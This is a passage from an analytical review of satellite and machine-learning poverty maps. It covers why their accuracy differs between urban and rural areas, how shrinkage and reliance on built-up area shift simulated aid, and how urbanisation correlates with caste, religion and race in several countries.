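Yeh and colleagues ran a similar test, applying their African model separately to urban and rural clusters in countries left out of its training data. They found that the model does more than separate cities from villages. Aiken and colleagues' results are compatible with that finding, since even their lowest rank correlation, 0.40, is well above zero. The dispute is about how much accuracy remains, which varies a great deal by country.

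### Rural places that look alike

If two villages look the same from above, no model can tell from the images which one is poorer. Aiken and colleagues compared pairs of places on 4,000 image features and found that rural pairs were more alike than urban pairs or urban-rural pairs.

The researchers warn against reading too much into the similarity of rural images. The features of a rural place were often averages over more image tiles, and averaging removes differences. Rural places were still more alike when the researchers compared single tiles, so averaging was not the only reason. But averaging can also make a description more precise, which would help a model. And if similar-looking images were the main problem, rural places should be harder to rank than urban ones in nearly every country, but they were easier in seven of the ten.

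Image features can also differ from place to place without helping much to predict poverty within a group. *Poverty rate prediction using multi-modal survey and earth observation data* (2023) compared image features from Ethiopia with answers to a household survey. The answers most closely related to the images included whether a household was urban, whether it was in Addis Ababa, whether it had a mud or dung floor, and how many televisions it owned. The researchers thought this explained why images improved poverty estimates for the whole country but did less well within urban or rural areas.

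Night-time lights have a more obvious weakness in the countryside, because farming produces little light. Crude early sensors might explain their poor record. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*, using three generations of sensors in 1,460 rural Chinese counties and in 265 townships. The oldest sensor records light from at least 25 square kilometres at a time, while the newest distinguish areas of 0.02 square kilometres or less.

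The newer sensors showed villages more clearly. In one village, their readings in the fields 3 km out were 7% of the reading at the central crossroads, compared with 67% for the older sensors. Yet this did not consistently improve predictions of farm output, income or poverty. Population density made much more difference. Gibson and colleagues compared predictions for townships above and below the median density, using lights together with data on climate, terrain and land cover. The figures for this comparison are averages across the sensors.

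| | R² in sparsely populated townships | R² in densely populated townships |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Poverty rate | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Electrification rate | 0.12 | 0.43 |

They attribute the problem to rural life itself, which is too dispersed and dimly lit for satellites to measure well. The evidence for this is strong for night lights but weaker for daytime images, because those show fields and roofs, and Engstrom and colleagues' rural model did well using such features. Some of the difference in the table could also arise because sparsely populated townships differ less from one another.

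Night lights can be a poor guide to differences in poverty over short distances, even where there are plenty of lights. In Sri Lanka, they explained 37 to 53% of the differences in average poverty between districts, but only about 0.1% of the differences between divisions in the same district. Light spreads beyond its source, so a poor village next to a bright town can look well lit.

### Mixed neighbourhoods

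Many city neighbourhoods contain both rich and poor households, and a map that gives one figure for the whole area hides the difference. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (2025) adds that unplanned growth can obscure inequality, so predictions based only on signs of urbanisation often correlate weakly with poverty.

Yeh and colleagues found that their model did somewhat worse where wealth varied more within villages and neighbourhoods. They suggest that varied surroundings may be harder for the model to interpret, or that the survey figure itself may be less reliable. The surveys interviewed about 26 households in each village or neighbourhood, so the random error in its average wealth is about a fifth of the typical spread among its households. A neighbourhood with twice the spread has twice the error, so even a perfect model would appear less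 accurate there.

Accuracy can also fall where a place's wealth differs from that of its neighbours. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, combined satellite data with mobile phone records to predict an index of household assets for 13,985 Sri Lankan divisions. Prediction errors were 10.8% higher for such divisions, and the link was stronger in models that used only satellite data. The models may smooth over local differences, giving a poor division next to rich ones too high a score, but Algama and colleagues had not confirmed this.

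### Displaced survey coordinates

The random shifts that the DHS adds to its coordinates matter more for comparing places close together than for telling a city from a distant village. In a city, the shift can be as much as 2 km, which can separate a slum from a wealthy district. In the countryside, the shift can be large enough that the satellite image misses the village. Yeh and colleagues used images 6.72 km wide, so a village displaced by more than 4.75 km in any direction falls outside the image.

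They estimated the effect of displacement by adding further random displacement to their data, measuring how quickly accuracy fell, and extrapolating back to a survey with no displacement. The existing displacement seemed to lower r² (squared correlation) by about 0.07, roughly the difference between their best and worst neural networks. Accuracy fell much less when they displaced only the training locations, so some of the measured loss comes from testing against displaced data, and a model can be better than its score on such data suggests. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) presents a training method that allows for uncertainty about each cluster's true location.

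Displacement cannot fully explain the pattern in Aiken and colleagues' results. For India, Mexico and the United States, they matched images to administrative boundaries instead of displaced points, and accuracy still fell within cities, the countryside or both.

### Possessions that are commoner in towns

The wealth index used as ground truth may exaggerate the difference in wealth between town and country. The DHS eventually added questions on land and livestock, but researchers who build their own index often leave these out. Yeh and colleagues used rooms, electricity, floor quality, water supply, toilets, phones, radios, televisions, cars and motorbikes. Aiken and colleagues' Mexican index counted twelve items, including internet access, hot water and air conditioning. Nearly all twelve need electricity or a network connection.

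Such an index can lower accuracy within the countryside by recording too little of the variation there. Two farming families without electricity or piped water may get the same score even if one owns twenty cattle and the other none. When scores are bunched together, random survey error makes up more of the differences between them. The same index also widens the gap between urban and rural averages, which makes national accuracy look better.

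Yeh and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they built the index. Alternative versions agreed closely with the original (r² between 0.80 and 0.98), but they drew on the same list of possessions and housing features, so they could not show the effect of leaving out land and animals. Comparing the index with consumption gave an r² of only 0.50 at village level.

Algama and colleagues found a similar gap in Sri Lanka. Across 331 districts, the rank correlation between their asset index and official estimates of consumption poverty was 0.65. The asset index identified 17 of the 25 poorest districts by consumption.

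Nakamura, Combes and colleagues (2023), in *Where Is Poverty Concentrated?*, found that living costs in 16 African countries were higher in cities, especially dense ones. Measures that ignore this, such as asset indexes that leave out rent, make urban households look better off than they are.

The results from the United States limit how much of the problem these indices can explain, because Aiken and colleagues used household income there and rural accuracy still fell.

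### Where the line between urban and rural falls

The definition of "urban" can change which group appears harder to map, even if the map stays the same. For the six places in the earlier example, a model that can only distinguish between villages, towns and cities predicts 15 for both villages, 45 for both towns and 75 for both parts of the city, so every prediction is off by 5.

| | Towns counted as rural | Towns counted as urban |
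|---|---|---|
| R² nationally | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| R² among rural places | 0.90 | 0 |
| R² among urban places | 0 | 0.90 |

Whichever group includes the towns, urban or rural, looks easy to map because it contains a large difference that the model can detect. Something similar may have happened in Sri Lanka because its official urban-rural classification is outdated. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that urban-looking places in the rural sample may partly explain why the rural model did better.

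Aiken and colleagues used each country's own definition of urban and rural, so "urban accuracy" means something different in each. The American definition of a rural area depends partly on whether its largest town has fewer than 20,000 people. The DHS surveys follow national definitions, and the share of clusters classed as rural ranges from 30% in Colombia to 64% in the Philippines.

*Where is Poverty Concentrated?* (Combes, Moellerherm and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the African study, describes two newer methods that each apply the same rule in every country. The Degree of Urbanisation uses fixed thresholds: a town needs at least 5,000 people living in adjoining grid squares with at least 300 people per square kilometre, and a city needs 50,000 people at a density of at least 1,500. The dartboard method identifies places that are unusually dense for their country by comparing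 the real map with one on which the population is scattered at random. Under the fixed thresholds, Egypt and Bangladesh count as almost entirely urban, which leaves few rural places on which to test a poverty map.

The choice greatly affects where poverty appears to be. Under official definitions, more than 80% of poor people lived in rural areas in 13 of the 16 African countries that Nakamura and colleagues studied. Under the Degree of Urbanisation, this was true of eight countries, and under the dartboard method of only two. In the median country, the urban share of the poor rose from 13% under official definitions to 21% under the Degree of Urbanisation, according to the World Bank's *Has extreme poverty been urbanized?*

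A consistent definition would make accuracy figures easier to compare across countries, but it would still depend on satellite images. Both methods need population figures for small grid squares, and the producers of those figures use built-up area seen by satellite to estimate where people live within a census district. A densely built industrial zone could therefore appear urban both in the images the poverty model uses and in the data used to check the model.

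## Which places are ranked too rich or too poor

Two kinds of error consistently bias a map, one in favour of cities and the other in favour of the countryside. A map can also be inaccurate within cities and within the countryside without consistently favouring either.

Shrinkage towards the mean tends to overestimate the wealth of rural places, because they are poorer on average, and some of them miss out on aid as a result. Reliance on built-up area has the opposite effect, because a model that has learned to associate buildings with wealth overestimates the wealth of crowded, poor city districts, and the urban poor miss out.

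### Why predictions shrink towards the mean

Models are usually trained to minimise squared errors, which penalises large errors especially heavily. Suppose some villages look the same from above, but half have a wealth score of 10 and half a score of 30. Predicting 20 for all of them gives an average squared error of 100. Predicting 10 gives an average of 200, because half the squared errors are zero and half are 400. The model does best by predicting 20, which is too high for the poorer villages and too low for the richer ones.

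Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this as hedging and summarise it with a straight line:

$$\hat{y}_i = k\,y_i + m + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a place's true wealth, $\hat{y}_i$ is its predicted wealth, $m$ is a constant and $e_i$ is random error. Shrinkage is zero when $k$ is 1 and grows as $k$ falls below 1.

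For a model that always predicts the average wealth of places that look alike, $k$ follows from the model's accuracy. Such a model's errors are unrelated to its predictions, so the covariance of predicted and true wealth equals the variance of the predictions:

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y},y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = R^2$$

A model with an R² of 0.75 should therefore have a $k$ of about 0.75. Pettersson and colleagues used about 69,000 African survey clusters and got R² values of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average $k$ of 0.79. With that $k$, a model would place a village that is 20 points below the average on their 100-point wealth index only about 16 points below it.

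These errors do not cancel out over larger areas. When the researchers averaged their predictions by district, $k$ was still only 0.83. Their model also overestimated wealth in poorer countries and underestimated it in richer ones, because it was trained on data from the whole continent. Surveyed places in Egypt average 59 points, compared with 33 for the full sample, so a continental map could make even Egyptian villages look too poor. If a model is trained on one country, its predictions shrink towards that country's average.

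A group's average prediction shrinks toward the overall average only if the images leave some doubt about which group a place belongs to. An ordinary regression given the official urban label would match the average wealth of both groups in its training data, because changing the weight on the label could remove any average error. Satellite models have to infer how urban a place is from the images. Suppose that true wealth averages +0.5 in urban places and −0.5 in rural ones, and that the chance of being urban, estimated from the images, averages 80% for urban places and 20% for rural ones. A model with no other information would predict 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3, for the average urban place and −0.3 for the average rural one, which reduces the gap between the groups from 1 to 0.6. The penalty in ridge regression can narrow the gap further.

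### How each error changes who gets aid

In an invented country, half of the places are urban and half are rural. Wealth follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) in each group, with an average of +0.5 in urban places and −0.5 in rural places, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. A programme gives aid to the poorest fifth of places.

If a map shows group averages of $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each group, the programme's cut-off $c$ solves

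$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c+\mu}{\sigma}\right)=0.2$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With the true values, the cut-off is −0.95. It selects 7.4% of urban places and 32.6% of rural ones, so urban places make up 7.4/40, or 18%, of the programme.

| | Urban places selected | Rural places selected | Urban share of the programme |
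|---|---|---|---|
| True wealth | 7.4% | 32.6% | 18% |
| Averages shrink to ±0.3 | 11.9% | 28.1% | 30% |
| Spread within each group halves | 1.1% | 38.9% | 3% |

In the second row, shrinkage brings the two groups' predictions closer together, and urban places receive aid instead of poorer rural ones. The third row represents a model that detects little besides built-up area. It gets both groups' averages right but predicts similar wealth for all urban places, so very few of them appear poor enough to qualify.

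The result depends on the ratio of the gap between the two averages to the spread within each group. That ratio is 1 in reality, 0.6 in the second row and 2 in the third. If a map shrank both in the same proportion, the order of places would not change and the programme would select the same places. Such shrinkage matters only for programmes with a fixed poverty line.

Halving the spread is a plausible assumption. If a least-squares model gets both group averages right, the standard deviation of its predictions within groups is about $\sqrt{R^2}$ times the true one, with R² measured within groups. A halved spread therefore means an R² of 0.25, close to the values implied earlier for Colombia, Peru and the Philippines. Whether the urban poor are left out of a programme in such a country depends on how much the model also narrows the gap between the groups.

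### Too rich in points but too poor in rank

Aiken and colleagues measured errors in predicted wealth and errors in rank separately. Their models overestimated wealth in rural places and underestimated it in urban ones, as one would expect from shrinkage toward the mean.

The errors in rank, which affect who is placed in the poorest fifth, varied more by country. On average, the maps ranked rural places too rich in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, but too poor in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. In Honduras and Indonesia, the difference in rank errors between urban and rural places was not statistically significant.

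A map can overestimate a place's wealth score and still rank the place as poorer than it should. In another invented example, a map's predictions reflect little more than whether a place is a village or part of a city, and the predicted gap between average village wealth and average city wealth is half the true gap.

| | True wealth | True rank (1 = poorest) | Predicted wealth | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
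| Village A | 10 | 1 | 34 | 1 |
| Village B | 30 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Village C | 50 | 5 | 36 | 3 |
| City district D | 20 | 2 | 44 | 4 |
| City district E | 40 | 4 | 45 | 5 |
| City district F | 90 | 6 | 46 | 6 |

The villages' average wealth rises from 30 to 35, but their average rank falls from 3 to 2. A programme for the two poorest places should reach village A and district D, but if it relied on the map, it would send the aid to villages A and B.

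### Simulated aid programmes in ten countries

To see how such errors affect aid, Aiken and colleagues selected places for their simulated nationwide programmes once using the survey's wealth figures and once using the map. The table shows the share of selected places that were rural, averaged over the 100 random splits of the data. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Rural share of all places | Rural share of aid, by survey | Rural share of aid, by map | Change in percentage points |
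|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 38.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 30.1% | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 56.2% | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 61.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 56.1% | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 57.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 94.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 41.8% | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
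| Philippines | 64.0% | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

The maps moved aid from rural to urban places in eight countries, and from urban to rural places in the Philippines and the United States.

The shifts are small in absolute terms. Each simulated programme in Peru covered about 57 places, so on balance the map replaced about three rural places with urban ones. In the Philippines, it replaced about two urban places out of 61 with rural ones. But a small shift can be a large loss for a group that was due little aid. Rural Peru lost 5% of its places in the programme, while the urban Philippines lost about a third, falling from 9.7% of selected places to 6.4%.

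All ten changes are statistically significant, but the 100 splits reuse the same survey, so the tests give little idea of whether a new survey in the same country would produce the same result. The simulations also count places rather than people, even though a Mexican municipality can be a village or a large city.

Most of the mistakes in these programmes probably came from choosing the wrong places within rural or urban areas, rather than from a shift between the two. In every country, at least 29% of the places the maps selected were wrong choices. In Peru, urban places made up less than 8% of the selection, so most of the wrong choices there must have been rural places that displaced poorer rural ones.

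Where nearly all of the poorest places are rural, errors can do little but lower the rural share. In Honduras, only 0.3% of the places that should have received aid were urban, so almost any swap between urban and rural places would replace a rural place with an urban one. In the United States, half of the poorest areas were rural, so errors could either raise or lower the rural share.

Aiken and colleagues link the direction of the shift to how closely wealth follows urbanisation. They argue that where the correlation is strong, shrinkage dominates and rural places lose aid, and that where it is weaker, the models rely too much on urbanisation and miss the urban poor. The United States, with a correlation of only 0.28, fits this account. The Philippines fits less well, because its correlation of 0.53 is higher than those of Mexico (0.51) and India (0.35), where rural places lost aid. The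 Philippines and the United States also had the least accurate models by R², but two countries are too few to tell whether low accuracy or a weak correlation matters more.

### Comparing the maps with random noise

Any imperfect measure of wealth will rank some rural places wrongly. To separate this general effect from errors specific to satellite maps, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the survey's wealth figures. They matched the noise to the satellite model's mean squared error, then ranked places by the noisy figures.

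The noise averages zero, so it does not change either group's average, but it widens the spread within each group. This makes the gap between the groups smaller relative to that spread, which has the same effect on ranks as shrinkage. In the invented country, noise with a variance of 0.5, which matches the errors of a map with an R² of 0.6, would raise the urban share of the programme from 18% to about 23%.

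In the Philippines and the United States, the satellite maps ranked rural places too poor but the noisy figures ranked them too rich, so general inaccuracy cannot explain why the maps there moved aid away from cities. In many of the other countries, the satellite maps moved less aid away from rural places than the noisy figures did. Aiken and colleagues suggest that reliance on built-up area partly offset shrinkage in those countries.

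Their argument is stronger than it first appears, because the noisy figures should be the better guide to who is poor. At an R² of 0.6, a least-squares model's predictions have a correlation of about 0.77 with true wealth, while true wealth plus noise of the same mean squared error has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.4}$, or about 0.85. The noisy figures should therefore misplace fewer rural places, but they tended to misplace them more. Something in the satellite models' errors seems to push rural places back down the ranking, as reliance on built-up area would. Alternatively, the models' errors may have differed in size between rural and urban places, whereas the added noise was equally large everywhere.

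### A direct test of the two causes

Aiken and colleagues also tested both explanations by comparing their 100 random splits. They measured shrinkage by how much narrower the spread of predicted wealth was than the spread of true wealth, and reliance on built-up area by the rank correlation between predicted wealth and the estimated probability of being urban. They then checked whether each measure correlated with the error in the rural share of aid across splits. More shrinkage should reduce aid to rural places, giving a negative correlation, while more reliance on built-up area should increase it, giving a positive one.

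| | Shrinkage and rural aid | Reliance on built-up area and rural aid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sign | negative | positive |
| Colombia | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Honduras | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| India | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Indonesia | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Kenya | −0.31 | 0.01 |
| Mexico | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Nigeria | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Peru | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| Philippines | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| United States | −0.11 | 0.47 |

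With 100 splits, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 could plausibly be due to chance. Only two of the twenty correlations are at least that strong, those for shrinkage in Kenya and built-up area in the United States. Even in the United States, built-up area accounts for only 22% of the variation between splits.

All ten correlations for the shrinkage explanation have the expected negative sign. But when the researchers replaced the poorest fifth with an average over all possible cut-offs, the correlations for Colombia and Mexico turned positive. Three of the ten correlations for reliance on built-up area have the wrong sign. Aiken and colleagues interpret the results as support for both explanations across countries, but the correlations are too small to justify that conclusion.

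The weak results do not refute either explanation, because the test was poorly suited to detecting their effects. Splits of the same survey probably differ little in how much the predictions shrink, so there is little variation to detect. The measure of shrinkage is also flawed, because a narrower overall spread does not change ranks if the gap and the spread within groups shrink in proportion, as the invented country shows. Comparing the predicted gap and spread with the true ones in each country would be a more direct test. Until someone does this, the case that the predictions rely on built-up area is good in the United States and plausible in the Philippines. In the other countries it rests mostly on the comparison with noise.

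### Why Nigeria fits neither pattern

Nigeria's map ranked rural places too poor on average, as did the maps of the Philippines and the United States. In Nigeria, rural places' share of aid fell from 93.1% to 90.7%, even though one would expect a poorer ranking to raise it.

The two results are compatible because the average rank covers all places, while aid depends only on those near the bottom. Take ten places ordered from poorest to richest, with V for a village and C for a city district:

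- True order: V V C C C V V V C C
- Order on the map: V C V V V V C C C C

The villages' average position falls from 4.8 to 3.8, so the map makes them look poorer overall. Yet the two poorest places are both villages, and a programme that used the map to find them would select only one village. Something similar may have happened in Nigeria, where the map could have ranked fairly well-off villages below poorer city districts while also putting a few urban places in the poorest fifth.

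Aiken and colleagues group Nigeria with the countries where shrinkage dominates, which fits the aid results but not the average ranks. Honduras and Indonesia are also hard to classify, because rural places there lost aid without any significant difference in average rank. Checking a map for this kind of bias therefore has to be done at the cut-off the programme will use.

### Rural wealth in East Africa

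Evidence from East Africa supports the shrinkage explanation. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied how well models estimate living standards in areas without surveys. The models overestimated living standards in poor regions, rural areas and economies that depend on a single sector, and underestimated them in richer, more urban and more diversified areas.

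The researchers then tried spatial methods, which use each place's location and can, for example, let the link between a feature and poverty vary from one area to another. These methods improved accuracy overall, but only marginally in the areas where the models had done badly. This makes sense if shrinkage is the cause, because knowing a village's location helps only if there is good information about similar places nearby. Ru and colleagues conclude that poor and rural regions need more representative training data and better satellite indicators.

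The result for Kenya, the only East African country in the ten-country study, is similar. Kenya's map ranked rural places too rich, and they lost 3.3 percentage points of the aid. But the results from Ru and colleagues concern estimated living standards, not ranks. In the Philippines and the United States, estimates of rural wealth were too high, yet rural places gained aid. Overestimated rural living standards in East Africa therefore do not prove that rural places there would lose aid.

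Errors may also be larger in unsurveyed areas than the ten-country simulations suggest, because splitting the data randomly often leaves training places close to test places. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues used phone and satellite data in a model that identified 87% of the poorest quarter of divisions under random splitting and 83% when they held out whole districts. When they held out one province at a time, the figure ranged from 94% in the prosperous Western Province to 46% in the Northern Province, which had been through a civil war.

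### When the ground truth hides urban poverty

A simulation can count only the urban poor whom the survey or census identifies as poor. Algama and colleagues trained their model to recognise divisions that fell below a cut-off on a census index of household assets. All 1,925 of them, about 14% of the total, were rural. The index is closely tied to settlement patterns. Only 1.6% of the poorest quarter of divisions were also in the most densely populated quarter, compared with the 25% expected if density and wealth were unrelated.

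A model trained without examples of poor urban places is likely to classify urban places as not poor, and those predictions will be scored as correct when tested against the same index. Algama and colleagues warn that the lack of poor urban divisions in their data does not mean Sri Lanka has no urban poverty, and they call for a measure that captures deprivation within cities.

The same problem could affect the eight countries where Aiken and colleagues used household assets to measure wealth. If asset indices make city households look better off than they are, the rural shares treated as correct in the simulations, such as 99.7% in Honduras, are too high. Some urban places that the Honduran map seems to have selected by mistake may then have been poor by other measures, such as consumption after rent.

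## How urbanisation correlates with race, religion, age and other protected characteristics

A map biased towards cities or the countryside disadvantages a protected group only if its members are more likely than other people to live where the map's errors do harm. Aiken and colleagues cited two works to support their claim that race, age and religion correlate with urbanisation.

### What the two citations support

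The first is "The changing status of women in India: Impact of urbanization and development", a 1997 article by Rabindra Nath Ghosh and K. C. Roy about how urbanisation affects women's position in society. Whether women are more likely than men to live in towns is a separate question, and official Indian figures lead to very different answers to the two.

According to the Ministry of Social Justice & Empowerment's *Handbook on Social Welfare Statistics*, 57.9% of rural women could read and write in 2011, compared with 79.1% of urban women. Women's literacy rate was 19 percentage points lower than men's in rural areas and 10 points lower in urban areas. But women made up 48.7% of the rural population and 48.2% of the urban population. So women's status varies with urbanisation, but sex itself hardly correlates with it. An error that follows the urban-rural line would affect women more than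 men only if sex correlated with urbanisation.

The other citation, Leo Kuper's essay "Religion and urbanization in Africa", is more relevant because it at least concerns one of the three characteristics that Aiken and colleagues name. They date it 2013, but it appears in the contents of *Readings in race and ethnic relations* (1972), so it describes Africa as it was more than fifty years ago. There was some evidence at the time for a link between religion and urbanisation. In South Africa's 1951 census, the share of Africans classed as "heathen" was more than twice as high in rural areas as in urban ones.

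Neither work is about race, age or disability. The general claim is still mostly right, but the evidence for it comes from censuses and official surveys.

### Caste, tribe and religion in India

India's census records religion, caste and tribe alongside residence. The figures are from 2011, the latest completed census. Scheduled Castes are the communities once treated as "untouchable", and Scheduled Tribes are mostly Indigenous peoples. Both are official lists, and they overlap with the religious groups in the table.

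| | Share of rural population | Share of urban population | Share of the group living in urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes | 11.3% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Scheduled Castes | 18.5% | 12.6% | 24% |
| Sikhs | 1.8% | 1.6% | 28% |
| Hindus | 82.1% | 74.8% | 29% |
| Muslims | 12.4% | 18.2% | 40% |
| Christians | 2.0% | 3.0% | 40% |
| Buddhists | 0.6% | 1.0% | 43% |
| Jains | 0.1% | 0.9% | 80% |
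| Everyone | | | 31% |

The religion rows come from the Ministry of Social Justice & Empowerment, and the caste and tribe rows come from Chandramouli's *Census of India 2011 Data Highlights* (2013). The last column is each group's urban population divided by its total population. The National Commission for Scheduled Tribes' *Scheduled Tribes in India as Revealed in Census 2011* gives the Scheduled Tribes' urban population as 10.4 million out of 104.2 million.

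In India, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are more rural than the population as a whole, while Muslims, the largest religious minority, are more urban. Prediction errors that disadvantage rural areas would therefore affect Scheduled Tribes most, and errors that disadvantage cities would affect Muslims more than Hindus.

Differences in urbanisation between India's religious groups changed little between 2001 and 2011. PRB's *Change Comes Slowly for Religious Diversity in India* reports that 26% of Hindus, 36% of Muslims and 76% of Jains lived in urban areas in 2001, each three or four percentage points lower than in 2011. The Scheduled Tribes have urbanised slowly, from about 98% rural in 1961 to 90% in 2011, based on population counts in Chandramouli's *Census of India 2011* (2013).

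Much of the difference in urbanisation between India's social groups has historical causes. Many tribal communities live in hills and forests where states and settlers arrived late, and colonial forest laws then took much of that land out of their control. Many Scheduled Caste families worked as landless labourers, which tied them to village landowners. Muslims had long lived in administrative towns and worked in urban crafts, and Jains had long worked in trade.

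National figures also hide differences between states. In Maharashtra, 44% of people from Scheduled Castes lived in urban areas, almost the same as the statewide share of about 45%. In Punjab, 27% did, compared with about 37% statewide. Mizoram is an exception to the usual pattern in India of tribal populations being mostly rural, since 94% of its people belong to Scheduled Tribes and about half of its population is urban.

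### How much a correlation of this size matters

In statistical terms, the Indian correlations are weak. For two yes-or-no traits, such as belonging to a group and living in a town, the correlation is

$$\phi = (p_u - p_r)\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $u$ is the urban share of the whole population, and $p$, $p_u$ and $p_r$ are the group's shares of the whole, urban and rural populations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the result is −0.14 for the Scheduled Tribes, −0.07 for the Scheduled Castes, 0.08 for Muslims and 0.06 for Jains.

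The Jain figure shows why this is a poor measure of who is exposed to a map's errors. Four in five Jains live in towns, so nearly the whole community would feel an error against cities. The correlation is tiny only because there are few Jains, and knowing that someone lives in a town therefore says little about whether that person is one. The group's urban share, $s_g$, is more useful. If a map's errors change an urban resident's chance of getting aid by $a_u$ and a rural resident's by $a_r$, the average change for group $g$ is $s_g a_u + (1-s_g)a_r$, and the difference between groups $g$ and $h$ is

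$$(s_g - s_h)(a_u - a_r)$$

Suppose a map lowers every rural Indian's chance of receiving aid by 3 percentage points and leaves urban residents' chances unchanged. Members of the Scheduled Tribes then lose 2.7 points on average, the whole population 2.1, Muslims 1.8 and Jains 0.6. The largest gap between groups, 2.1 points between the Scheduled Tribes and Jains, is smaller than the 3-point rural loss because each group has both rural and urban members. The gap between Hindus and Muslims is only about 0.3 points.

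The argument from urbanisation alone is limited, because both factors must be large for a group to suffer much. In the simulated Indian programme described earlier, the map lowered the rural share of selected places by only 0.7 percentage points. However, the formula assumes that a map treats a group's members like everyone else in the same kind of place. That assumption fails where groups live in separate villages or neighbourhoods, and the real difference could then be much larger or smaller.

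### Race in the United States

In the United States, minorities as a whole are more urban than the white majority. In 2018, they made up 43% of the urban population and 22% of the rural population, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Racial and ethnic minorities made up about 22 percent of the rural population*. "Rural" here means outside metropolitan areas, where about one in seven Americans lives. These figures imply that roughly 8% of minority Americans and 18% of non-Hispanic white Americans live in rural areas.

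Hispanic people, the largest minority in the United States, and Black people are both underrepresented outside metropolitan areas. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Growing Racial Diversity in Rural America* counts 4.1 million Hispanic people in non-metropolitan areas in 2020, or 9.0% of the population there. Hispanic people were 18.7% of the national population, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021). Combining the two counts gives a share of about 20% in metropolitan areas. Non-Hispanic Black people made up 7.7% of the non-metropolitan population, compared with about 12% nationally.

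The racial makeup of rural America varies widely by region. More than 80% of the rural Black population lives in the South, and half of the rural Hispanic population lives in areas that once belonged to Mexico, where Hispanic people make up over 30% of rural residents, according to the Center on Rural Innovation's *Who lives in rural America*. Indigenous groups are the largest rural minority in eastern Oklahoma, the Four Corners area, much of the northern Great Plains and most of Alaska, according to Brookings' *Mapping rural America's diversity and demographic change*. A map that underestimated rural poverty would therefore affect few people from racial minorities in rural Iowa, where most people are white, but it could affect many in the Mississippi Delta or on a reservation.

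The reasons differ by group. Slavery and then sharecropping kept most Black Americans in the rural South until the early twentieth century. Between 1915 and 1970, more than 6 million left the South in the Great Migration, mostly for cities in the North and West. They went to cities partly for work and partly because they were excluded from many small towns. The Center on Rural Innovation found that 65% of the more than 1,200 rural counties outside the South had a known history of Ku Klux Klan activity or "sundown town" policies, which kept Black people out. Native Americans lost most of their land to the United States, which confined many of them to remote reservations. More recently, jobs have drawn Hispanic workers to rural areas. Nearly 14% of Hispanic people live in counties where meatpacking provides more than 5% of employment, compared with around 8% of white people.

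The correlation between urbanisation and race in the United States is also changing. *Uneven growth and unexpected drivers of ethnoracial diversity* (2024) reports that rural areas are becoming more diverse because their Hispanic and multiracial populations are growing and their white population is shrinking. In 2020, minorities made up 32.5% of rural children and 21.6% of rural adults, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy. A check of whom a map's errors affect would therefore go out of date even if the map did not change.

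Published figures differ partly because sources define "rural" differently. The Carsey School counts 3.5 million Black people in rural America, while the Center on Rural Innovation estimates 4.8 million, mainly because it uses a wider definition. The Census Bureau defines urban areas by densely settled land instead of county borders, which should come closer to what a satellite image shows. Under that definition, the share of people living in urban areas is lowest in the Midwest (74.3%) and highest in the West (88.9%), with the South at 75.8%, according to HispanicAd's *Nation's Urban and Rural Populations Shift Following 2020 Census*.

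### Ethnicity in England and Wales

The urban concentration of minorities is even stronger in England and Wales, where 81.7% of people were white in the 2021 census. In rural England the share is well over 90%. The Independent listed 14 local authorities where most residents were not white. The highest shares were in the London boroughs of Newham (69.2%), Brent (65.4%) and Redbridge (65.2%). Outside London, the list included Slough, Leicester, Luton and Birmingham, which are also urban.

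Labour recruitment explains much of why ethnic minorities in Britain are concentrated in cities. After the Second World War, employers recruited workers from the Caribbean and South Asia for factories, foundries, textile mills, public transport and hospitals, most of which were in cities. Later arrivals often joined relatives there. A prediction error that would mostly harm minorities in India's hills would therefore mostly harm the white majority in rural England.

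### Race and religion in Africa

South Africa has the clearest figures for race. In the 1996 census, the first after apartheid, fewer than half of Black South Africans lived in urban areas, compared with more than four-fifths of people officially classed as Coloured (mostly of mixed ancestry), about nine-tenths of white people and nearly all South Africans of Indian descent.

In South Africa, government policy made urbanisation correlate with race. The Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Black South Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country, which the government later enlarged to about 13%. Until 1986, pass laws limited Black people's ability to move to cities. Indian South Africans descend largely from sugar plantation workers and traders who came to Natal under British rule, and most of their families later moved to towns.

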